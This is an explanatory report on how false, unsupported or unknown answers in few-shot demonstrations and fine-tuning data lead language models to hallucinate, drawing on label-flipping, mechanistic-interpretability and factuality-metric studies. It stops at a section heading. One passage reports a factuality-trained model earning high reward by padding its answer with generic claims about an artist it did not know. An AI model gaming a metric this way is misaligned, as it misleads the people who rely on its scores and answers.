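# How flawed few-shot demonstrations and instruction data contribute to hallucination in large language models

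## What hallucination is and how examples teach a model

A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by the input it was meant to rest on. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating until it has an answer. Much of how it answers comes from worked examples that users put in the prompt and from the thousands of prompts paired with written answers that developers train it on. If those examples are false, are incomplete, or require facts the model never learned, the model can learn to make things up.

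The definition covers two failures, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In factuality hallucination, the output contradicts real-world facts or has no basis in them. For example, a model asked about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower reports the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. In faithfulness hallucination, the output departs from what the user supplied. For example, a model summarizes a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in a mountain range.

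Older terms from summarisation research distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. An extrinsic addition may well be true. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds a completion date that appears nowhere in the reference text. Whether that is a fault depends on what the answer was supposed to be based on. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the term more strictly, treating hallucination as separate from factuality because it can be identified by comparing the answer with the evidence the model should have used, without the outside authority needed to judge factuality. This report follows Ye, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Cognitive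 Mirage* and uses the wider sense, which covers both factual errors and departures from that evidence.

### From raw text to a model that answers

Training starts with pre-training on a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a higher probability to each actual next token. The result is a base model, and the facts it can produce from its weights alone are its parametric knowledge. A base model has been trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it may continue a question given on its own with another question.

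Base models hallucinate even before anyone gives them question-and-answer examples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that pre-training produces errors even on an error-free corpus. Their clearest case is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data helps to predict. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Huang and colleagues list other causes, including rare and outdated facts, randomness in choosing tokens, and training on human ratings that favour agreeable answers. Alansari and Luqman find causes at six stages of development, from data collection to use. Faulty examples are one of several causes, and correcting them would not supply the facts a model lacks.

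Next usually comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instruction data, meaning prompts $x$ each paired with a target answer $y$, and train the model to reproduce the targets. The standard procedure minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the target. Nothing in this formula refers to truth. A false target and a true one pull on the weights in the same way.

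Fine-tuning is much better at changing a model's behaviour than at adding knowledge, and it can even make stored facts harder to retrieve. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared a base model used for text completion with its instruction-tuned version used through the chat interface. The base model's recall score was 0.116 higher, and it scored higher on every type of fact tested. Because the two setups differed in interface as well as weights, the tuning may not explain the whole gap.

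In-context learning does not change the model's weights $\theta$. The user places demonstrations, each an input with its answer, before the real question, and the model computes $p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$. The demonstrations affect the answer only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning on an example changes the weights, which the model uses for every later answer, including answers on subjects the example didn't cover, even though the example's text is no longer present. The model can also copy a fact directly from the prompt, but it can use a fact from instruction data only after many small adjustments have stored it in the weights.

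### Two signals in every example

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stick to What You Know* that factual examples in fine-tuning carry "two intertwined signals": how to answer and what to claim. Demonstrations in a prompt do the same. For example, the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" with the answer "Warsaw" shows a manner of answering (a place name, no hedging, no source) and also asserts a fact about Curie. The model gets both signals, though whoever wrote the example may have cared only about the manner.

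For demonstrations there is a well-developed theory of how the signals act. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents hang together. To predict the next word of a biography, a model has to work out that it is in a biography, where a nationality tends to follow a name. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property of a document a concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 (a 2020 model from OpenAI) put the highest probability on "Polish". On their account the model averages over the concepts that might lie behind the prompt:

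$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\, d(\text{concept}).$$

Each demonstration shifts the second factor. For an idealised kind of pre-training text, they proved that the weight on every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as demonstrations are added, provided the concepts differ enough to outweigh the oddness of a prompt that joins unrelated examples.

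A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for hallucination. Suppose a list of birthplace questions could represent either of two tasks, "give the true birthplace" or "give any plausible city". The first task starts out 1,000 times as probable as the second, but a false answer is 20 times as probable under the second. The odds in favor of the truthful task fall to 50 to 1 after one false demonstration, 2.5 to 1 after two, and 1 to 8 after three. A model with the right city in its weights can still output a wrong one, because the prompt has made the truthful task less probable than the other.

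Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 demonstrations of someone answering yes-or-no questions in a given persona. As demonstrations were added, the model's answers shifted towards the persona slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off. A Bayesian formula predicted held-out answers with a correlation of 0.98, but only when it gave each demonstration somewhat less weight than the one before. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses a cleaner setting, where the evidence has an exact value. There, the evidence grows in direct proportion to the number of demonstrations, but if the demonstrations fit the competing tasks equally well, it stays at zero however many there are. For example, a hundred correctly answered birthplace questions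 fit "answer if you can" and "always name a town" equally well. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) therefore checks both whether a set of demonstrations singles out one concept and which parts of that concept a model recovers.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models. The demonstrations helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, which suggests that false answers in them should be harmless. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of labels depends on model size and the number of demonstrations. It compared correct labels, random labels, and arbitrary symbols that a model could only decode by studying the pairings, on 16 classification datasets. As models grew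 and demonstrations were added, performance stayed flat with random labels but rose steeply with arbitrary symbols, and the gap between correct and random labels widened. Small models therefore mostly recognise a familiar task and ignore whether the answers are right, while larger ones also pick up the mapping from input to answer, even when it is wrong. Both experiments used models that are now old and tasks with a fixed set of labels, which leave little room for a model to invent an answer. The second paper also leaves open whether larger models learn something new from the pairings or only match them to concepts from pre-training.

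A prompt can also describe the task in words. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a written description as a prior, a starting belief that demonstrations then revise, and calculate how many demonstrations it is worth. For a regression problem with five unknowns, a precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 demonstrations. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it describes the wrong task, it is worth fewer than five before any demonstrations arrive. Without step-by-step reasoning, language models made far less use of very specific descriptions than the ideal calculation would, but most came close to it with reasoning enabled. Regression is very different from question answering, but a line such as "answer only if the passage names the place" may still influence a model less than its author expects when demonstrations contradict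 it.

### Four defects in a set of examples

Questions about birthplaces can illustrate all the ways an example can be flawed. The simplest flaw is a false answer, such as "Paris" for Marie Curie's birthplace, which anyone can catch by checking an encyclopaedia.

An answer can also go beyond its input. Suppose the example supplies a short passage about Curie's two Nobel Prizes, asks for her birthplace according to the passage, and answers "Warsaw". The answer is true, but the passage never mentions Warsaw, so the example teaches the model to supply missing information from outside the passage. When the model does this for a less famous person's birthplace, it invents one.

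An answer that is true but unknown to the model is harder to spot. For instance, an example might ask for the birthplace of a provincial doctor whom the pre-training corpus mentions once, and give the correct village. The model cannot recall the village, so learning to reproduce the answer trains it to guess. This defect depends on the model as much as on the example, so an answer that suits a large model may be bad for a small one. It also depends on how one tests for knowledge. Becker and colleagues ask the base model five differently worded questions about each claim and sample two answers to each question. They count the claim as known if the model gives an answer that implies it for at least two questions and an answer that contradicts it for no more than two. They applied this test to 3,468 crowd-written exchanges from the Open Assistant project and found that about a fifth of the claims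 that needed knowledge were unknown to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba.

Missing abstention is a defect of the whole set of examples, since each example can be correct on its own. For instance, a set might pair fifty birthplace questions with correct towns that the model can recall, but include no answer such as "I don't know" or "the passage does not say". Huang and colleagues count missing abstention among the causes of hallucination in fine-tuning, which has traditionally trained models to complete every answer and given them no way to express uncertainty.

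These defects can occur together. If an example's answer names the doctor's village but its passage omits it, that detail is both unsupported and unknown. To attribute hallucination to one defect, researchers therefore have to hold the others fixed, and many experiments do not do this.

### How experiments measure hallucination

The usual measure for short answers is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer equals the reference answer, usually after ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It is easy to compute but sometimes too strict, since "Warsaw, Poland" is marked wrong when the reference is "Warsaw". Its larger weakness is that "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring rewards guessing. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, one that abstains on the rest scores 60%, while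 one that guesses and gets 4 more right by luck scores 64%, despite giving 36 false answers.

Longer answers mix true and false statements, so researchers split them into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. "Marie Curie, a physicist, was born in Paris in 1867" contains three, and two of them are true. The best-known measure built on this idea comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. For a response $y$ with claims $A_y$ and a chosen knowledge source $C$, such as Wikipedia,

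$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it actually answers. In the original test, which used biographies, ChatGPT as it stood in 2023 scored 58.3% and abstained on 14.2% of the people.

The formula measures precision, not how much a response leaves out. It also gives every claim equal weight, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes, and this encourages padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a response from a model trained to score well on factuality. The model said it did not know the artist Kubota Beisen, then described Japanese art of the period in general, and the response earned a high factuality reward.

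Refusals cause the most confusion, because some studies change how they are scored but still call the metric FActScore. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported. One of their fine-tuned models declined to write 252 of 500 biographies and had a FActScore of 76.4, although 56.2% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported. Excluding refusals, as the original definition does, lowers its score to about 52. An ordinarily tuned model refused 4 times and scored 34.1, which hardly changes when refusals are excluded. The gap between the two models therefore shrinks from 42 points to about 19. Over the same 500 prompts, the ordinarily tuned model produced 5,061 supported claims, compared with 2,561 for the model that refused more often.

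## False answers in the prompt and how models copy them

Demonstrations with wrong answers barely reduce a model's accuracy in some experiments and halve it in others. The dispute began with Min and colleagues, who tested six models, each used in two ways, and counted them as 12. Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points when they replaced the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions. When they made every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement that correct demonstrations gave it over a prompt without demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. On classification, its score dropped by nearly 10%.

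### Why experiments on wrong labels disagree

Random labels are a weak test of how false labels affect a model, because some of them are correct by chance. In a task with two labels, 16 randomly labeled demonstrations contain about eight true answers and eight false ones. On the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, these should largely cancel out and leave the model's predictions close to what they would be from pre-training alone. If every label is wrong, all 16 demonstrations support the same wrong rule.

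Averages hide a good deal as well. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and looked at each one separately. They fitted a straight line to accuracy $y$ against the percentage $s$ of demonstrations with correct labels,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s,$$

and called the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. In their set-up it averaged as much as 0.309, which means a loss of about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong demonstrations. On single datasets it ran from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value came from a hate-speech dataset, where all-wrong labels cost GPT-J as much as 80 points.

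Their second measure asks how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}.$$

If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 70% with random ones and 50% with no demonstrations, correct demonstrations add 30 points, and 10 of those, or a third, come from the labels being right. The other 20 come from features that random labels leave intact, such as the format.

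The averages make the models look more robust to wrong labels than they are. On the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, the models struggled to classify anything even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. The 80-point loss, however, overstates the effect of wrong labels. The hate-speech dataset has far more examples of one label than the other, so reversing the labels also reverses their proportions in the prompt, and that alone can shift a model's answers. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels on datasets of this kind, the sensitivity fell, but it was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model.

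The effect of wrong labels also depends on how the model's answer is chosen. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the text, while the "channel" method picks the label that makes the text most probable. Min and colleagues used both, and some of their best-known comparisons rest on the channel method, which Yoo and colleagues found less sensitive to wrong labels. A more detailed task description in the prompt also lowered sensitivity, while adding demonstrations, from 1 up to 16, raised it.

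Larger models tend to follow false labels in the prompt more than smaller ones do. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class on six two-label tasks and reversed a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the reversed task perfectly would score 0%. With every label reversed, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models barely changed. The GPT-3 family, including its 175-billion-parameter model, fell only to the level of guessing, so parameter count alone does not explain the differences between models.

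Wei and colleagues studied when a model adopts a reversed rule, but a smaller effect is enough to matter for hallucination. A model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 50% has not learned the reversed rule, but it now gives false answers to many questions it used to get right. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found a drop of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly recent small model. It judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative with 90.4% accuracy with no demonstrations, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight reversed ones. A single reversed demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks.

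Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels, citing an "override rate" of zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model and doesn't support the conclusion or count against it. The accuracy figures are more useful, and on one task even reversed demonstrations raised accuracy. When asked to spot duplicate questions, the model scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 78.4% with correct ones and 71.6% with reversed ones. Evidently the demonstrations helped by showing the model what the task was, even when their labels were false.

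Instruction tuning does not reliably protect models against false demonstrations. When Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, a base model, fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below guessing. But text-davinci-002, which is also instruction-tuned, fell to 22.5%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a kind of fine-tuning that removes the protection seen in Flan-PaLM. Developers train a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that it has to work out from the demonstrations what each one means. Models trained this way also learned wrong meanings from the prompt, following reversed labels again although nobody had trained them on any.

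The two sides' findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Wrong labels do little harm when they are few or inconsistent with each other, or when the model mainly needs to see the format, but they do a lot of harm when they all follow the same wrong rule and the model is capable enough to learn it.

### Where the false answer takes over inside the model

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked inside models to see where false demonstrations affect them. They used 14 text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and topic. In their main condition, permuted labels, all examples of a class in a prompt had the same wrong label. For example, articles about sport might all be labelled "business", and articles about business "science". One milder condition used random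 labels, and another used half correct and half permuted labels.

The experiments used 1,000 prompts of each length for each model and dataset, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. They measured calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a model's general tendency to favour one label. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 0.15 with random labels and 0.12 when half the labels were correct, so the correct labels did not fully offset the false ones.

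A model shown wrong labels could lose accuracy because it copies them or because it picks labels haphazardly. Datasets with more than two labels can separate these explanations, because haphazard errors would be spread over all the wrong labels. GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations assigned to the input's true class. With 40 demonstrations, it chose that label twice as often as with none.

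To find out where this happens, the authors read off the model's answer before it had finished computing. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, works in layers. At each token it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. Part of a layer consists of attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens. The rest, called the MLP, processes what is already at that token. After the last layer a matrix $W_U$ turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies this last step early, to the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

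$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Because the method uses the model's own output step and trains nothing new, a correct answer at this layer is fairly strong evidence that the hidden state already favours it.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false demonstrations. After what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model on all but one dataset, and stopping Llama-2-7B after layer 19 did so on all 14. The researchers call this "overthinking".

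They then removed parts of the late layers by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
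| GPT2-XL | permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

Removing GPT-J's late layers raises its accuracy with false demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers helps almost as much, while removing only the MLPs has almost no effect, which suggests that the harm comes from the heads that attend to the demonstrations. The evidence from the other two models is weaker. GPT2-XL gains 2.6 points without its late layers, and GPT-NeoX gains less than one, which is within the margin of error. Even without its late layers, GPT-J remains far below the 65.5% it reaches with correct demonstrations. Stopping at the critical layer also helped on most datasets when the demonstrations were correct, so false answers can't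 be the only reason the late layers reduce accuracy.

The early layers seem to rely on what the label words ordinarily mean. A test on one sentiment dataset replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". If the model were simply learning a new code, in which "positive" means negative and truth plays no role, the early layers should behave the same with either set of labels. But predictions read from the early layers beat chance despite the false demonstrations when the labels were the real words, and did not when they were letters.

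### The heads that copy

Earlier research had identified induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Halawi and colleagues looked for "false induction heads", which do something similar with classes. These heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input and raise the probability of those incorrect labels.

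They searched with a toy dataset in which the model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. For each head $h$ they computed a prefix-matching score:

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i).$$

Here $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the share of the head's attention on the label $y_i$ when the model is about to label $x$, and $L$ is the number of labels. Suppose the new word is "beet" and the prompt labels both "tomato" and "garlic" as "sport". A head gives 0.30 and 0.25 of its attention to those two labels, and 0.16 in total to the labels of four words from the other classes. Its score is $0.55 - 0.16/2 = 0.47$. A head that gives 0.10 to each of the six labels scores $0.20 - 0.40/2 = 0$.

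Head scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. Setting the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J (about 1% of the total) to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and permuted labels across the 14 datasets, with little loss when the demonstrations were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads also directly raised the score of the permuted label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of heads.

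Heads chosen on a toy task about vegetables also mattered for news topics and film reviews, which is impressive. Still, removing them left more than half of the gap, and it closed just 15% of the gap when only half of the labels were false. The authors suggest that they may have missed some of the components involved. They add that setting a head to zero can put the rest of the network into states that never occur in normal use, which could lower accuracy for unrelated reasons.

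### From copying a label to applying a rule

Copying can explain a false answer when that answer is already in the prompt. But if the demonstrations give wrong birthplaces for Marie Curie and Albert Einstein, and the model is then asked about someone else, it is unlikely to answer with either of those towns. To give a wrong birthplace for that person too, the model would have to do something more general than copying.

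Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found a mechanism that lets models learn an error from demonstrations and apply it to new questions, at least in arithmetic. They gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then asked for 3+3. All six models they tested learned to answer 7 at least some of the time, and they gave such off-by-one answers more often with more demonstrations. With eight, Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) did so almost every time. The answer to the final sum never appeared among the demonstrations, so the models could not have copied it.

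They traced the behaviour in Gemma-2 (9B), a model from Google, with a method called path patching. They ran one prompt with ordinary sums and one with the off-by-one sums, moved the output of a single head from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model's answer went from 7 back towards 6. Three groups of heads turned out to matter:

- Previous-token heads act at the answer in each demonstration. They look back to the equals sign, where the model had already computed the ordinary sum, and record that the answer is not the expected one.
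- Function-induction heads act at the final equals sign. They pick up this information from the demonstrations and add the "+1".
- Consolidation heads, in the last two layers, appear to combine everything into the final answer.

Each head in the second group contributes a different part of the result. One head makes $x+1$ more likely, another makes $x$ less likely, and a third makes all digits above $x$ more likely. Replacing the outputs of six function-induction heads with their outputs on ordinary sums reduced accuracy on the off-by-one task from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same with six random heads changed very little.

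Ye and colleagues connect this to the earlier work by treating both tasks as having two steps, $z = f(g(x))$, where $g$ gives the ordinary answer and $f$ applies the change that the demonstrations introduce. In Halawi and colleagues' task the change swaps labels, and here it adds one. Removing the heads responsible to make models more truthful creates a problem, because the mechanism that reproduces a user's mistakes also seems to carry out unusual but legitimate instructions. Without the same six heads, accuracy fell sharply on sums in base 8 and on decoding a Caesar cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

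The paper acknowledges that every twist it studied was some sort of shift, that all the tasks were synthetic, and that the set of heads it identified did not fully pass the paper's completeness tests. It suggests that models might pick up "belief-modifying functions" from a conversation in a similar way, but it does not test this.

*Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to think that models do more than copy from demonstrations. When the correct label is missing from all the demonstrations, induction heads have nothing to copy, yet accuracy stays well above what the model achieves without demonstrations. The researchers argue that demonstrations work largely by suppressing information irrelevant to the task. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may well answer "President", but demonstrations labelled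 by sex rule out that answer and leave "Male". The researchers identified "denoising heads" that do the suppressing, and without these heads, accuracy on the missing-label questions dropped almost to zero. They studied how models get answers right, so it is still an open question whether false demonstrations can make these heads suppress the truth.

### False answers before factual questions

The evidence so far concerns labels and sums. Testing whether false demonstrations make a model invent facts requires putting false facts before questions that the model can otherwise answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, but they used the heading "wrong answer" for the false demonstrations and the final question after them, where the true demonstrations had "answer". This is a flaw because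 a model that gives a wrong answer under that heading is arguably following the prompt.

The same group fixed this in a second paper. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, first selected questions from two collections of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly six times out of six after three true demonstrations. Then they asked it again after three false ones, with the ordinary heading "answer". They drew these from a list of 20, in which the capital of France is Berlin, Jane Austen wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and the chemical symbol H stands for helium. (One of the 20 is hardly false at all: it gives the speed of light as 300,000 kilometres per second.)

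The table shows the percentage of these known questions that each model got wrong. For comparison, it includes results for a prompt with one true demonstration and an instruction to be factual.

| Model | TriviaQA, truthful prompt | TriviaQA, false demonstrations | Natural Questions, truthful prompt | Natural Questions, false demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 | 15.9 | 8.2 | 23.5 |
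| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.9 | 18.3 | 9.7 | 21.8 |

The truthful prompt is needed as a baseline. The questions were selected because the model answered them correctly under one particular prompt, so it will get some of them wrong under almost any other. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried several harmless prompts, including ones that resemble ordinary user requests, and the same three models still got 3% to 14% of known questions wrong. The false demonstrations add the difference between the columns, which is 12 to 15 points for Gemma and Mistral but only about 4 or 5 for Llama. This comparison is imperfect because the two prompts also differ in the number of demonstrations and in the instruction.

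The effect carries over to facts, but it is weaker. Between 76% and 89% of the known answers stayed correct after three false demonstrations. One likely reason is that a sentiment task has only one wrong answer, which the prompt repeats, while the prompt for a question about Solomon's mother contains none of its many possible wrong answers.

After false demonstrations, Gemma named Mary instead of Bathsheba as the mother of Solomon, Mistral said the stars on the American flag were red, and Llama named John F. Kennedy as the first chancellor of reunified Germany. None of these answers is on the list of 20, so the models can't have copied them from the prompt. They seem instead to have followed a rule such as "give a wrong answer of the right kind", which would fit the off-by-one experiments. The false demonstrations may also simply have disrupted recall. Three examples aren't enough to tell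 which explanation is right, and the link to false induction heads or function-induction heads is still a guess.

Simhi and colleagues found better evidence that the models still had the right answers available. They added a sentence to the start of the prompt, telling the model to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". After false demonstrations, this corrected about half of Mistral's errors on known questions, 17% to 21% of Llama's and 9% to 15% of Gemma's. It helped in fewer than 3% of cases on questions the models had never answered correctly, since an instruction can't supply a fact the model lacks. The sentence is easy to add, but it left most of Llama's and Gemma's errors on known questions uncorrected.

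*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusions" for errors like these, in which a model answers wrongly even though it can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models giving wrong answers with high certainty although they can give the right ones. A filter that catches only low-confidence answers would miss these errors.

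### Wrong reasoning and newer models

A demonstration can also contain bad reasoning. In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration includes the steps that lead to its answer. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang and colleagues (2022) rewrote these steps by hand, changing both the intermediate results and the wording that connected them, so that the steps no longer logically supported the answer. According to *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), previous work had found that invalid demonstrations have little effect on performance. That paper proposes showing the model a valid and an invalid line of reasoning together.

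This resembles the random-label result, and the same explanation may apply. Nonsensical steps still show the model that it should work through a problem in stages, but they contain no consistent mistake for it to learn. This doesn't mean faulty reasoning in demonstrations is harmless. Worked examples that all contain the same error, such as forgetting to carry a digit, would be much closer to permuted labels or off-by-one sums, which do change models' answers.

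The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newest, the Gemma 3 models from 2025 that Krishna Kumar tested with reversed labels, have at most 12 billion parameters. These results are hard to extrapolate to current systems. Larger models followed reversed labels more closely, but instruction tuning made PaLM more resistant, and today's leading models are both larger and more heavily tuned. Many also reason at length before answering, which might help them notice that Berlin is not the capital of France. Researchers could easily test this by putting the 20 false pairs before questions that a current model reliably gets right and comparing its answers with and without reasoning.

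## Demonstrations that leave information out

A demonstration can teach a model to make things up even when everything in it is true. For example, a prompt might ask a model to turn customers' emails into order records with fields for customer, item, quantity and delivery date. In one demonstration, the email contains no information about the delivery date, but the record correctly lists "14 March" because the person who wrote the demonstration looked it up in the company's order system.

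The model itself can also lack information, as when a demonstration gives a true answer that the model could not have recalled. The set of demonstrations can lack information too, if none of them leaves a field empty.

### How one unsupported date changes the task

On the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, a model weighs up which task the prompt probably represents. Here the two candidates are "report only what is stated" and "fill every field". The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.8 for reporting and 0.2 for filling. When an email has no delivery date, a date still appears in the record with probability 0.05 if the task is reporting and 0.6 if it is filling. After $n$ demonstrations with such a date, the odds are

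$$\frac{P(\text{fill})}{P(\text{report})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.05}\right)^n = 0.25 \times 12^n.$$

One demonstration makes "fill every field" three times as likely as "report only what is stated", and two make it 36 times as likely. The first demonstration causes most of the increase in the chance that the model invents a date for the next incomplete email, which rises from 16% with no demonstrations to 46% after one and 59% after two.

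With the same numbers, a clean set of demonstrations may not help. A complete email with a complete record fits both tasks equally well, so ten of them leave the chance of an invented date at 16%. A demonstration with an incomplete email and an empty date field is evidence for reporting, but it is weaker than the evidence an invented date gives for filling. Its probability is 0.95 under reporting and 0.4 under filling, so it multiplies the odds of filling by only 0.42. It would take about three of these to offset one invented date.

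In this calculation, every demonstration is equally informative, but Bigelow and colleagues found that later ones count for somewhat less. There is also little direct evidence. The closest experiments used false labels and off-by-one sums, so their answers were wrong, not merely unsupported. A direct test would keep the emails the same and change only whether the date field is empty or filled.

### Giving the model an empty field to copy

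*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured records from documents, distinguishes between a field with a value, a field marked as empty (null) and a field that is absent from the output. Supplying a value where the correct record has null is a hallucination, while leaving out a field that has a value in the correct record is an omission. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a maintenance report that records that a motor overheated but not why. The model should record the cause as unknown instead of assuming that the cooling system failed.

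*Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023) found that models given demonstrations made many of their errors on easy examples by giving an answer when the correct one was "None". For instance, in a sentence about a Roman soldier who "died 5th century AD", a model labelled the word "die" as a person.

Sometimes the required format leaves no truthful option. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting records from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields the model cannot fill. The model writes a hash sign as a placeholder for ordinary text, and may write null only where the format explicitly allows it. But if a field accepts only certain values and has no default, the model must use the first one listed. On an order form whose status field accepts "delivered", "in transit" and "cancelled", this rule would mark every order of unknown status as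 delivered. A demonstration that followed the rule would have the same defect as the invented date.

The obvious fix is to allow null in every field that a document might not mention, and to use null in at least one demonstration. Few studies have measured how much this helps in extraction. The best available evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have added demonstrations of questions that the text does not answer.

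### True answers the model does not know

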